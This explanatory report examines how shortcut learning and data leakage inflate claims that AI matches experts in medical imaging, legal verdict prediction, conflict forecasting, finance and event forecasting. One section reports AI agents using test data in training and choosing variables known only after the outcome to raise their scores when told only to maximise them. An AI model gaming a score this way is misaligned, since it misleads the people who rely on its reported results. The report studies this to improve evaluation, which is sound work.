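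DeGrave and colleagues report that the resulting network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain. It lost about half of its advantage over chance, which is an AUC of 0.5. They then trained a network on the Spanish images, where the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. Its AUC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they tested it on the first dataset.

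DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap, but it remained when they used simpler models and when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They then swapped the left–right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The swap raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient from about one in a million to about one half. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. The estimate for the infected patient was still about 99% with the other marker, so the network must also have used other features.

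This study included no radiologists, but other researchers were already comparing COVID-19 models with them. *Radiologist-Level COVID-19 Detection Using CT Scans with Detail-Oriented Capsule Networks* (2020) describes one such attempt. DeGrave and colleagues did not test that model, so their result does not refute it, but they warn that some CT systems had been trained on similar combinations of sources. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) gives shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models.

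A model can pass external validation and still rely on a shortcut if the new hospital has the same confound. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Some of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore have come from cues other than signs of COVID-19 in the lungs.

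A network can also learn to recognize chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, instead of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two large X-ray collections fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. A network that relies on drains could do well at many hospitals yet miss the untreated patients in the emergency room who most need the diagnosis. One sample image in *CheXNet* shows a correctly detected collapsed lung with a tube already in place.

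A lower score on new data does not prove that a model used a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two datasets from the same institution and got AUCs of 0.76 and 0.67. The second dataset extended almost a year further into the pandemic, so a change in the patients or the disease could also have made the task harder.

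### Matching the patients

Matching can test for confounds within a single hospital. Researchers select sick and healthy patients who are similar in every recorded respect except the disease, and see whether the model can still tell them apart.

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, 3% of them labelled as showing a fracture. Their network predicted fractures from the images with an AUC of 0.78. A model given no image reached 0.89 using data about how the X-ray was ordered and taken, such as the scanner, the department and whether the order was marked as a priority. Adding the image to these data did not improve the result.

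Some of this procedural information reflects medical judgment. A doctor who suspects a fracture may order an urgent X-ray, and a network could recognize urgent orders from the image with an AUC of 0.79. A fracture model that uses such signs of urgency relies partly on the ordering doctor's suspicion.

For the matched tests, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and paired them with similar images without a fracture.

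| How they chose the images without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these and on hospital procedures | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance. If the researchers had matched patients only on age and sex, they would have missed the problem.

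Matching can also make the medical task harder. Patients without a fracture who had fallen and received an urgent X-ray may have other injuries that are hard to distinguish from a fracture, so removing shortcuts may not explain the whole drop in performance. Researchers can also match only on what a hospital has recorded. Badgeley and colleagues noted in 2019 that the largest public X-ray collections did not include details of how hospitals had taken the images.

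They did not compare their own network with doctors, but they did re-examine an earlier hip-fracture network by William Gale and colleagues, who claimed "radiologist-level performance" in their paper's title. The AUC of Gale's network stayed at 0.99 after matching. This test was weaker because they had fewer variables available, and they did not repeat the comparison with radiologists. Still, the result gives some reason to think that Gale's network was detecting fractures.

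Differences in design may explain why. Gale's system first found the hip joint and cropped the image around it, which removed much of the surrounding area where markers appear. It then examined the joint at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues shrank whole X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced each one to ten numbers, using a network originally trained on everyday photographs. This may have removed much of the detail needed to see a fracture. Their result is strong evidence against their own model, but not against hip-fracture models in general.

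### Predicting diet from knees

Researchers can also look for confounds by training a network to predict something the image should not reveal. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays your knees show if you drink beer they don't* describes a 2024 study in which Brandon Hill and colleagues used knee X-rays from a large US osteoarthritis project to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

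These predictions of diet probably relied partly on recognizing the clinic. A related paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), reports identifying the clinical center from a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy. If eating habits differ between centers, a network that recognizes the center can predict diet. Sex may also have contributed, since men tend to have larger knees and drink more beer. Hill's team tried to remove the unwanted signals but had only marginal success.

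The model that predicted beer drinking was not compared with experts, because nobody expects a radiologist to tell from an image of a knee whether someone drinks beer. But its AUC of 0.73 is close to the 0.75 that the rebuilt CheXNet achieved for pneumonia on NIH images. An AUC of that size is therefore weak evidence of medical skill on its own, even when the prediction sounds medically plausible.

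### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find the problem, including in newer kinds of imaging. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, June 2026) examined photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. It used calf images of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. The images came from two machines of the same model.

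Each machine left a recognizable pattern in its images, caused by factors such as broken sensors and electronic noise. Bender and colleagues corrected the images and removed much of the visible difference, but a network could still identify the machine with an AUC of 1.0, and with an AUC of 0.98 from patches 3 millimeters across. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

They then selected training sets with different correlations between machine and disease. At a correlation of 0, knowing which machine was used gives no information about whether a person has the disease, and at 1 or −1 it settles the question completely. A network trained at 0 performed consistently across test sets. A network trained at −0.5 did well when the test set had the same correlation or a stronger one, but its AUC fell as the correlation weakened or reversed. Networks trained at 1 or −1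 relied entirely on the machine.

Even a correlation of 0.25 between disease and scanner produced noticeable bias. If half the people are sick and each of two machines scans half of the whole group, this correlation means one machine scans 62.5% of the sick people and 37.5% of the healthy ones. Hospitals that pool their data could easily have an imbalance of that size.

Balancing the training data prevented the bias, although the machines remained recognizable. Balancing also required discarding some patients' data, which can make predictions less reliable when data are scarce. The two machines were different versions of the same model, so two machines of the same version might have differed less. The study did not compare the networks with doctors. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) found that patient sex can also serve as a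 shortcut in this type of imaging.

Chest X-ray models still have similar problems. In 2025, *Mask of Truth* tested networks on images with different parts hidden and found strong evidence of shortcut learning in chest X-rays. The scores showed no such evidence in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, but the researchers warn that shortcuts can be harder to see there. These studies do not establish how often the strongest models of late 2026 rely on signs of the hospital or scanner. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) points out that developers increasingly build medical systems on large pre-trained models, so a shortcut in one of those models can carry over into many systems.

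## Case records written after the outcome was known

Hospital files, court judgments and historical databases are convenient for testing predictions because they already contain the outcomes. But people often write or complete these records after the outcome, and the records contain leakage when the outcome influences what they write.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) mentions a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Doctors usually prescribe those drugs after making the diagnosis, so a new patient would not be taking them yet, and there is little left to predict for a patient who is.

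Readers can spot an input like this in the list of variables. Leakage is harder to see when it is in the wording of a text, as it often is in studies of court decisions.

### Facts taken from a judgment

A lawyer who forecasts a verdict works from the claim, the other side's response and the evidence. Researchers can rarely get such documents in large numbers, so most studies of "legal judgment prediction" use published judgments. Researchers remove the ruling and give the model the section that describes the facts. The judge wrote that section knowing the result, and often to justify it. The judge may have left out facts that made no difference, and a remark that the claimant "failed to establish" something hints at who lost.

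Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, follow a review by Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols in separating three easily confused tasks. In outcome identification, a program looks for the verdict in the full judgment, and a keyword search can be enough. In outcome categorization, it works from a document written after the decision, usually with the verdict removed. Outcome forecasting is the only one of the three in which it works from documents that existed before the verdict.

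*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 argument by Medvedeva and McBride that only a small part of the research on legal prediction forecasts future judgments in the strict sense. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which keeps a running list of flawed studies, cites a 2023 review led by Medvedeva that found faults in 156 of 171 legal papers. The faults included inputs that the model should not have had and training data more recent than the test cases.

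Mumford and colleagues gave 41 final-year students, 30 of them in law, the facts sections of cases about the right to a fair trial at the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the court had found a violation. The students answered correctly 51% of the time. Always answering "violation" would have scored 60%, because 60% of the cases they reviewed had ended in a violation. Law students who had studied this court or its cases did no better (48%) than computer science students with no legal training (49%).

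A model could therefore beat these students by learning which verdict is more common. The students were not practising lawyers, and Mumford and colleagues accept that expertise could raise the score a lot. They did not test a model on the same cases. Still, if a model predicts verdicts well from facts that barely help trained readers, the wording of the judgment is an obvious possible explanation.

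### Two comparisons on Employment Tribunal cases

The UK Employment Tribunal decides disputes between workers and employers, such as claims of unfair dismissal or unpaid wages. Two overlapping teams have compared models with legal experts at predicting its decisions, and they got opposite results.

In *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024), two experts, both doctoral students specializing in employment law, predicted the outcomes of 1,371 cases more accurately than several models did. The experts and the models worked from short statements of the facts and claims, which the language model GPT-4 had extracted from the judgments. The possible answers were that the claimant wins, partly wins or loses, or "other". The experts' average accuracy was 69.3%. The best model, a version of Google's T5 that the researchers had trained on about 12,000 cases, reached 62.4%. GPT-4 scored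 around 54%, and BERT scored 44.6%, slightly less than the 45.1% it would have scored by always answering that the claimant loses.

Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the judges knew the result when they wrote, and that both the models and the experts might have picked up hints from the judges' language.

In July 2026 Watson and colleagues published a study that measured such hints. They used summaries from the earlier project but predicted the outcome of each claim separately, since a judgment in their data decides 2.5 claims on average. They trained models on 32,030 claims whose outcomes the language model DeepSeek had extracted from the judgments, and tested them on 1,128 claims that a human expert had labeled after reading the full judgments. Two doctoral students in employment law predicted the test outcomes from the same input as the models, typically about 80 words of facts and a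 four-word description of the claim.

The score was macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three possible outcomes (win, loss and other), each with equal weight. The experts scored about 0.51 and the best model scored 0.623. That model was a simple one, which adds up weights for the three-word phrases it finds in the text. DeepSeek scored 0.47 when it received no examples and 0.54 when it received five. (Watson and colleagues write that all the models beat the experts, but the 0.47 does not fit this.)

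### Looking for the giveaway phrases

The annotators also marked every test claim whose text revealed the outcome, for example by mentioning that the tribunal had struck the claim out. Of the 1,128 claims, 289 (25.6%) were marked by at least one annotator. The standard classifiers all did better on these claims than on the rest, except for a model that counted single words, which did slightly worse. Watson and colleagues suggest that this model could not use phrases like "was unfairly dismissed", which reveal the result only when the words are taken together.

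Leaks in 25.6% of the claims are enough to affect the results. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the clean claims and reads off the answer to every leaky one. Leakage then adds 0.256 × (1 − 0.6), or about 10 points, to its accuracy. But the experts had the same text and could also read off the answers, so the leakage probably raised both scores. It can explain the model's lead only if the model made more use of it than the experts did. A fairer comparison would use only the 839 claims that neither annotator marked, but Watson and colleagues report the split for their models and not for the experts.

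The best model used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. The researchers then had DeepSeek flag each phrase that plausibly revealed the tribunal's decision, without showing it how much weight the model gave the phrase. The 200 flagged phrases (4%) tended to carry more weight in the model than the others. For example, "claimant failed to" counted strongly towards a loss.

Watson and colleagues used this list in three experiments. They trained a model on the flagged phrases alone, masked those phrases in the original model's test texts, and trained a new model on texts without the phrases.

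| Predictor | Macro-F1, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Two legal experts | about 51 |
| Model trained only on the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| Original model, flagged phrases masked in the test | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.6 |
| Original model | 62.3 |

The 200 phrases were enough to beat the experts, yet removing them reduced the model's performance very little, because they overlap with other information in the text. The retrained model used other words that were nearly as predictive, and it stayed about ten points ahead of the experts.

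Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can extract genuine legal signals once the giveaways are removed. They may be right, but their list of giveaways is rough. A law professor and a doctoral candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 22. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 20 and with the professor on 16, close to the 15 expected from coin tosses on a yes-or-no question.

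Some flagged phrases look harmless, such as "unauthorised deduction from", which a claimant could have written before any hearing to describe a common claim about wages. The model may have learned from it that such claims often succeed, which is a fair basis for a forecast. If the list contains many phrases like this, the score of 56.1 overstates how well a model can perform from leakage alone.

The list will also have missed some leaks. A judge can hint at the result through the choice of facts, and a search for three-word phrases can't find a fact that the judge left out. The score of 61.6 was therefore measured with only the most recognizable leaks removed, and we don't know how close to it the model would come on documents written before the decision.

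In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues compared how well models predicted European Court of Human Rights decisions from documents written before the judgment and from summaries taken from judgments. According to Watson and colleagues, the models did worse with the earlier documents. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leakage, because the earlier documents can also lack relevant facts that came out later in the case.

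### Why the winner changed

Experts were ahead in the 2024 tribunal study, and AI was ahead in the 2026 one. The change in the test is a more likely explanation than progress in AI, because the model that won in 2026 counts phrases, a technique much older than GPT-4.

One difference is that Xie and colleagues weighted each outcome's F1 score by how common the outcome was, which gave the experts 0.672 and T5 0.564. They also reported the score for each outcome, so we can calculate the averages with equal weights.

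| 2024 predictor | Wins | Loses | Partly wins | Other | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.708 | 0.802 | 0.391 | 0 | 0.475 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 0.594 | 0.633 | 0.331 | 0.217 | 0.444 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 0.639 | 0.554 | 0.431 | 0.133 | 0.439 |
| T5 | 0.650 | 0.734 | 0.117 | 0 | 0.375 |

If each column is weighted equally, the experts' lead over the best model shrinks from 0.108 to 0.031, and the best model becomes GPT-3.5 instead of T5. Much of this change comes from the "other" column, where the experts got none of the 11 cases right. Those 11 cases count for a quarter of the equally weighted average, though there are 1,371 cases in total.

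The 2026 study weighted the outcome categories equally throughout, so "Other" made up a third of the score but only 11.7% of all claims. An expert who never chose it could not have scored above 0.67, even with perfect judgment on wins and losses. The trained models had thousands of examples to teach them when a tribunal is likely to defer a decision or ask for more evidence. This knowledge is useful, but it is a narrower advantage than understanding which side has the better case.

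In the 2026 study, the model did outscore the two experts on this test, and the flagged phrases do not explain its lead. But the study can't support the claim that the model forecasts tribunal decisions better than lawyers do, because neither the model nor the experts made any forecasts. Watson and colleagues also warn against reading the result as superior legal reasoning. The audit weakens the 2024 result in the same way, since the experts did better at categorizing summaries of finished cases, not at forecasting.

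### The same fault in other sciences

Legal research is the largest entry on a list of leakage findings that Kapoor and Narayanan keep at Princeton University. In 2023 they collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By its last update in May 2024, the list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, including medicine, ecology and computer security.

Kapoor and Narayanan use the word "leakage" more broadly than this text does. Their eight types also include testing a model on the data that trained it, letting the same patient appear in both training and test data, and choosing an unrepresentative test set. Nine of the 41 reviews on their list report inputs that the model should not have had, or data from the future. Those nine account for 242 of the 648 papers, 156 of them in law, though some of the 242 may have only other faults. The total of 648 does not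 estimate how common leakage is in science as a whole, since it adds up whatever reviewers in each field happened to examine. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

To find out how much such errors change the conclusions, they re-examined research that predicts civil wars from facts about a country, such as its income, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method. These papers compared the models with this simple baseline, not with a panel of experts.

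Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers, of which 12 tested their predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four of the 12, the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. If four of the 12 papers had been picked at random, the chance of picking those four would have been 1 in 495.

One of the four papers used stand-ins for the outcome as variables. The other three mishandled missing values. Researchers often fill gaps in their data with estimates based on the rest of the dataset. If they do this before separating the training data from the test data, the filled-in values can carry information from one to the other. One team made this mistake, and the other two wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in.

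After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had affected the logistic regressions too, but the complex models gained more from it. Leakage can therefore create a lead even when both sides have the same flawed data. The same could happen in a comparison with human experts if they ignore a cue that the model picks up.

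Correcting the errors left open whether complex models can predict wars better, because the tests were often too small. One of the other papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, and the 95% confidence interval for its model's AUC of 0.85 ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

### AI agents that choose their own inputs

Researchers increasingly have AI agents build prediction models, and the agents select the variables, write the code and report the score. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, tested two open-source systems that do research on their own and found that they sometimes used test data during training.

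Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, studied which variables agents chose when building a model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The data included variables that nobody could know at the time of the prediction, such as the total length of the hospital stay and complications that arose during it.

In September 2026, agents running on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra used at least one such variable in all ten of their runs when their only goal was a high score. When the instructions said that the prediction had to be possible at admission, neither used any in ten runs. In August, two older models broke this rule more often, DeepSeek-chat in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four. In a chat run, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the variables with and without the rule.

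The agents may have chosen the leaking variables without meaning to cheat. A mechanical procedure that used no language model and added whichever variable most improved the score chose them too. Asking a person or a machine for the highest score on old records encourages leakage unless the request rules it out.

Leaking variables can raise a model's score a lot. An earlier analysis of hospital deaths, which Bao and colleagues used to calibrate their artificial data, measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser alarm settings. It rose from 0.242 with variables known at admission to 0.444 with the leaking ones added. AUC rose less in Bao and colleagues' tests, so a study that reports only AUC can make the problem look smaller than it is.

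### Dating every input

To control for leakage, researchers can fix the moment of prediction, check when each input became available, remove those that came later, and then train and score the model again. The difference between the original and new scores estimates how much the late inputs contributed. If the study compares the model with experts, the same cutoff should apply to the information the experts see.

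Bao and colleagues turned this into an automatic check. For a prediction made 24 hours after admission, it would sort some typical hospital data as follows.

| Input | When it becomes available | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory values, up to 24 hours after admission | Before the prediction | Keep |
| Last laboratory values of the stay | Usually after it | Remove |
| Length of stay | At discharge or death | Remove |
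| Procedures during the stay | Possibly after it | Remove unless dated earlier |
| A "risk score" of unknown origin | Unknown | Remove until someone documents its sources |

(The hospital data they used for this task did not allow the exception for procedures, so they removed them all.)

A variable calculated from several others is not available until the last of them is known. A score that combines age with length of stay, for example, must be excluded because length of stay is known only at discharge. The check traces each variable back to its sources because names are unreliable. When Bao and colleagues disguised the names of the leaking variables, a filter based on names failed, but the agents still chose those variables and the check still detected them.

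Dates can also be misleading. For one collection of records from Chinese hospitals, the check accepted diagnoses marked as present on admission. But doctors may recognize a disease only days after the patient arrives with it, so the mark doesn't show that they knew about it at admission. Bao and colleagues have not yet had clinical experts validate their labels.

The method is harder to apply to text. In the tribunal cases, the claim form and the employer's reply would pass, since both sides file them before the ruling. The judge's account of the facts would fail however many phrases researchers masked, because the judge wrote all of it afterwards. Rescoring properly would require the original filings, which researchers mostly cannot access. Even these filings would not be enough if a language model had been trained on the ruling or could find it with a search engine.

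## Forecasts tested on events that have already happened

In tests of how well language models forecast elections, wars or prices, as in tests on court rulings, the outcome is usually known before the test begins. Researchers can avoid this problem with a live test, recording the predictions before the outcome exists, but they may wait months or years for the answers. Most have preferred the backtest, which uses events whose outcomes they already know. They choose a past date, limit the model to what people knew by then, and ask what happened next. As with court rulings, this limit is hard to enforce because the model's training data or a search may reveal the outcome.

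### Claims of human-level forecasting in 2024

In 2024 several papers reported that language models had caught up with human forecasters. The papers usually used a crowd forecast as their expert baseline, which combines the predictions of many people on a platform such as Metaculus. A crowd forecast is hard to match because it tends to be more accurate than most of the people in it.

That September, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, criticized four of these papers in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The company disclosed its stake in the question, because much of its work would be obsolete if simple systems could forecast better than people.

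By its account, the best of the four was *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Danny Halawi and colleagues. Their system searched for information before answering and, according to the abstract, on average "nears the crowd aggregate". Its Brier score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149 (lower is better). Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the system's improvement on that baseline was about 70% of the crowd's. The crowd's lead was 0.03, and elsewhere in the paper Halawi and colleagues treat a difference of 0.02 as a large margin.

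In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported that the median forecast of twelve language models was not statistically different from a human crowd's. They had only 31 questions and counted two forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so any score up to 0.271 would have counted as equally good, including the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time.

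Long Phan and colleagues made the boldest claim, in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. They used GPT-4o with two prompts and a basic search. The model beat the Metaculus crowd only after they adjusted its forecasts, and FutureSearch asked whether it would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted in the same way. FutureSearch also reported data contamination, and Halawi said the result did not carry over to another set of questions.

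In the remaining paper, Elvis Hsieh and colleagues compared crowd forecasts on the platform Manifold from April 15, 2024 with model forecasts from an unspecified later date. The model could have had newer information than the crowd, since the main safeguard against this was Google's date filter.

FutureSearch concluded that AI could already outperform average, or even experienced, human forecasters, but thought it very unlikely that any existing system was close to matching the crowd or the top 2% of Metaculus users.

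### Questions that give away the answer

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) examines how backtests go wrong. Sometimes a forecaster can work out the answer from the question's inclusion in the test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher can use this question in a 2025 test because her death in 2022 settled the answer. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can therefore deduce that the answer is "no" without considering her health.

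Halawi's team used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036, which could hardly have resolved that early unless the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset could be answered this way, without forecasting. In a 2025 dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%.

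Leaks on this scale have a limited effect. If a model with an average Brier score of 0.179 gets perfect scores on an otherwise typical 3.8% of the questions, its average improves by 0.038 × 0.179, or about 0.007. If 10% of the questions leak, the improvement is about 0.018, more than half the gap between Halawi's system and the crowd. The crowd doesn't get this help, because its members predict before anyone knows which questions will resolve early. Researchers can prevent this leak by keeping only questions whose answer they could have confirmed by the test date, whatever it turned out to be.

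Questions written after the event can contain stronger cues. Forecasting platforms don't supply enough good questions, so some researchers use language models to turn news articles into questions that someone could have asked earlier. But news articles mostly report things that happened. One question in a dataset by Hui Dai and colleagues asks whether, in early November 2024, someone will find a body in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street. The sensible forecast before the event would have been close to 0%, but a forecaster who knows that the question came from a news article should say "yes".

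Question sets written from news articles also miss some questions. In 2024, it would have been fair to ask what a company's revenue would be in late 2025. If the company shut down early that year, the answer is zero, but journalists write less about companies that no longer exist, so someone working from news articles is unlikely to write that question.

To measure such cues, Paleka and colleagues used a form of partial-input control. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on part of each dataset and tested it on later questions without any news. Its original training data predated the outcomes. DeBERTa scored over 80% on Dai's yes-or-no questions, where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%, and up to 80% on the four-option questions, where chance was 25%. After they rebuilt the four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, DeBERTa still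 scored 55%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, mostly written by people before the outcome, it scored 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% expected from chance.

These scores show that the cues exist, but not that the models in published studies used them. DeBERTa was trained on questions from the same source, whereas a general-purpose model usually answers without such training. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated earlier results.

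A partial remedy is to add altered copies of the questions with the opposite answer. An event's appearance in the test is then weaker evidence that it happened, but the questions remain oddly specific. Paleka and colleagues estimated, by a judgment they call subjective, that over 90% of Dai's questions were ones nobody would have asked before the event.

### Search results and memories from after the date

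Forecasting systems usually search for news, and in a backtest the search has to exclude anything published after the chosen date. Search engines offer date filters, but a website can update a page without changing its date, or show current headlines beside an old article. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organization of atomic bomb survivors, with results limited to January through September 2024. One result dated January 14 mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee didn't announce until that October.

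Even when pages are dated accurately, a search engine ranks old ones using later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only with COVID-19. A search for "October 7" in pages from before 2022 favored articles about conflict in the Middle East. For comparison, they searched for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, and the results did not mention the battle. A model can use such rankings to infer which topics are about to matter, though Paleka and colleagues could not prove that later events caused the rankings.

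*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a defence with four layers:

- a date filter in the search engine
- a language model that discards results whose content is too recent
- date limits on the system's other tools
- a block on the websites that report the outcomes

These layers can catch many late pages, but none changes how the search engine ranks the pages that remain. Discarding pages can also make the test too easy, because the filter removes articles updated after the event, including some that may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome and misled forecasters at the time. A search that only matches words avoids the ranking problem because it doesn't use a model trained on later text, but it may find worse material.

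Even without searching, a model may also have access to the outcome through its training data. Researchers usually guard against this contamination by testing on events after the training cutoff, the date when the developer says the model's training data end. But developers publish that date as a rough guide for users, and later stages of training may include newer material.

A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no record of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues gave its cutoff as November 2023 in the prompt, it produced the correct date, November 15. The date may have been a guess, since Reuters had reported in October that a meeting was planned. Still, the example suggests that a model's answers about what its training data covers are a poor check for contamination.

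The model's release date is a safer limit, because its original training data can't include anything that happened later. The developer can still add newer facts through hidden instructions. A reported copy of the instructions for Claude, whose cutoff was November 2024, included Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Using the release date also leaves few events to test on, because developers replace their models quickly and only short-term questions can open and resolve between one release and the next.

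### Replaying the past from a frozen archive

*Hindcast* (2026) addresses the search problem with a fixed archive. It takes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a crowd forecast. For each question, the researchers choose a moment before the outcome and let the model search only Reddit posts from before then. Reddit's monthly public snapshots stay the same after capture, whereas websites and Wikipedia articles keep changing.

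The researchers then compare the model's forecast with the market price at the same moment, which removes any head start the model may have had in Hsieh's comparison.

Freezing the archive doesn't remove what a model learned in training. *Hindcast* therefore includes a run in which the model gets no archive, so its accuracy comes only from general knowledge, reasoning and any outcomes it remembers. The difference between the two runs estimates how much the archive adds. But if the model remembers an outcome, it does well in both runs, and it may beat the market price without forecasting anything. To rule this out, researchers would need to use events from after the model's release.

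### Company earnings and share prices

Choosing a test period is especially hard in finance. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) points out that market conditions change and outcomes are noisy, so a short period after the training cutoff may not separate skill from luck. A longer period adds data, but mostly from years covered by the model's training data. The three usual safeguards are relying on the developer's stated cutoff, telling the model to answer as of the past date, and asking the model when its knowledge ends.

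Telling a model to ignore what happened after a given date may not work. *HindsightBench* (2026) explains that a model asked for trading ideas as though it were September 2008 can draw on what it has read about the crash. It also cites a 2025 study of AI trading systems whose Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell by half after the training cutoff. A change in the market could explain some of the drop, but remembered prices would produce the same pattern.

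In 2024, Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev of the University of Chicago released the best-known comparison with human experts in this area. They gave GPT-4 companies' financial statements, asked whether earnings would rise or fall, and reported that it was right more often than professional analysts. Most of the years they tested fell within GPT-4's training period.

The researchers defended the result by noting that they had removed the companies' names and the dates, that GPT-4 could rarely guess either from the figures, and that it did about as well on a year after its training cutoff. A smaller model trained specifically for the task was about as accurate, so it seems a model can reach that level using the information in the financial statements, without remembering outcomes.

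These checks are sensible but not conclusive. A model can fail to name a company and still have learned associations with its figures, and one year of later results is a small sample. The comparison is stronger than an ordinary backtest, but it still depends mainly on years that GPT-4's training data could have covered.

In 2026 a team at Tsinghua University removed company identities from a test of AI stock trading and controlled for the models' training periods. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes how ten models managed portfolios of Chinese shares in a simulation that ran until April 10, 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. Five of the ten models beat the index.

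The researchers then subtracted the returns that came from the general types of share each portfolio held. The remainder, called alpha, may reflect skill at picking individual companies. Alpha was 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and negative for the other nine models. Qwen's high return therefore came from holding types of share that did well, and a score based only on total returns would have made it look like an expert stock picker.

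Klement's title claims more than this test can show. The study is weaker evidence about how AI compares with professionals, because no human fund managers took part in the comparison Klement describes. It also covers only one country's market. Hiding the companies' identities kept the models from using legitimate background knowledge as well as remembered prices, so they might do better in real use.

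### ForecastBench and the price of a bet

In a live test, the outcome hasn't happened yet, so a model can't recall it from training or look it up. But it can copy human forecasts. On Manifold, for example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds the market price and repeats it will match the crowd without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues propose giving models the crowd forecast and measuring how much they improve on it.

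ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has two types of question. Dataset questions come from templates applied to series of numbers, such as share prices or counts of violent events. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

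Cassi AI built the top system. A one-sided test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for claiming a difference. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions, Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like forecasting because they often require judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions suit a machine that can quickly look up data and calculate base rates. They can also be repetitive. In an earlier count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, which Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflict and followed two templates.

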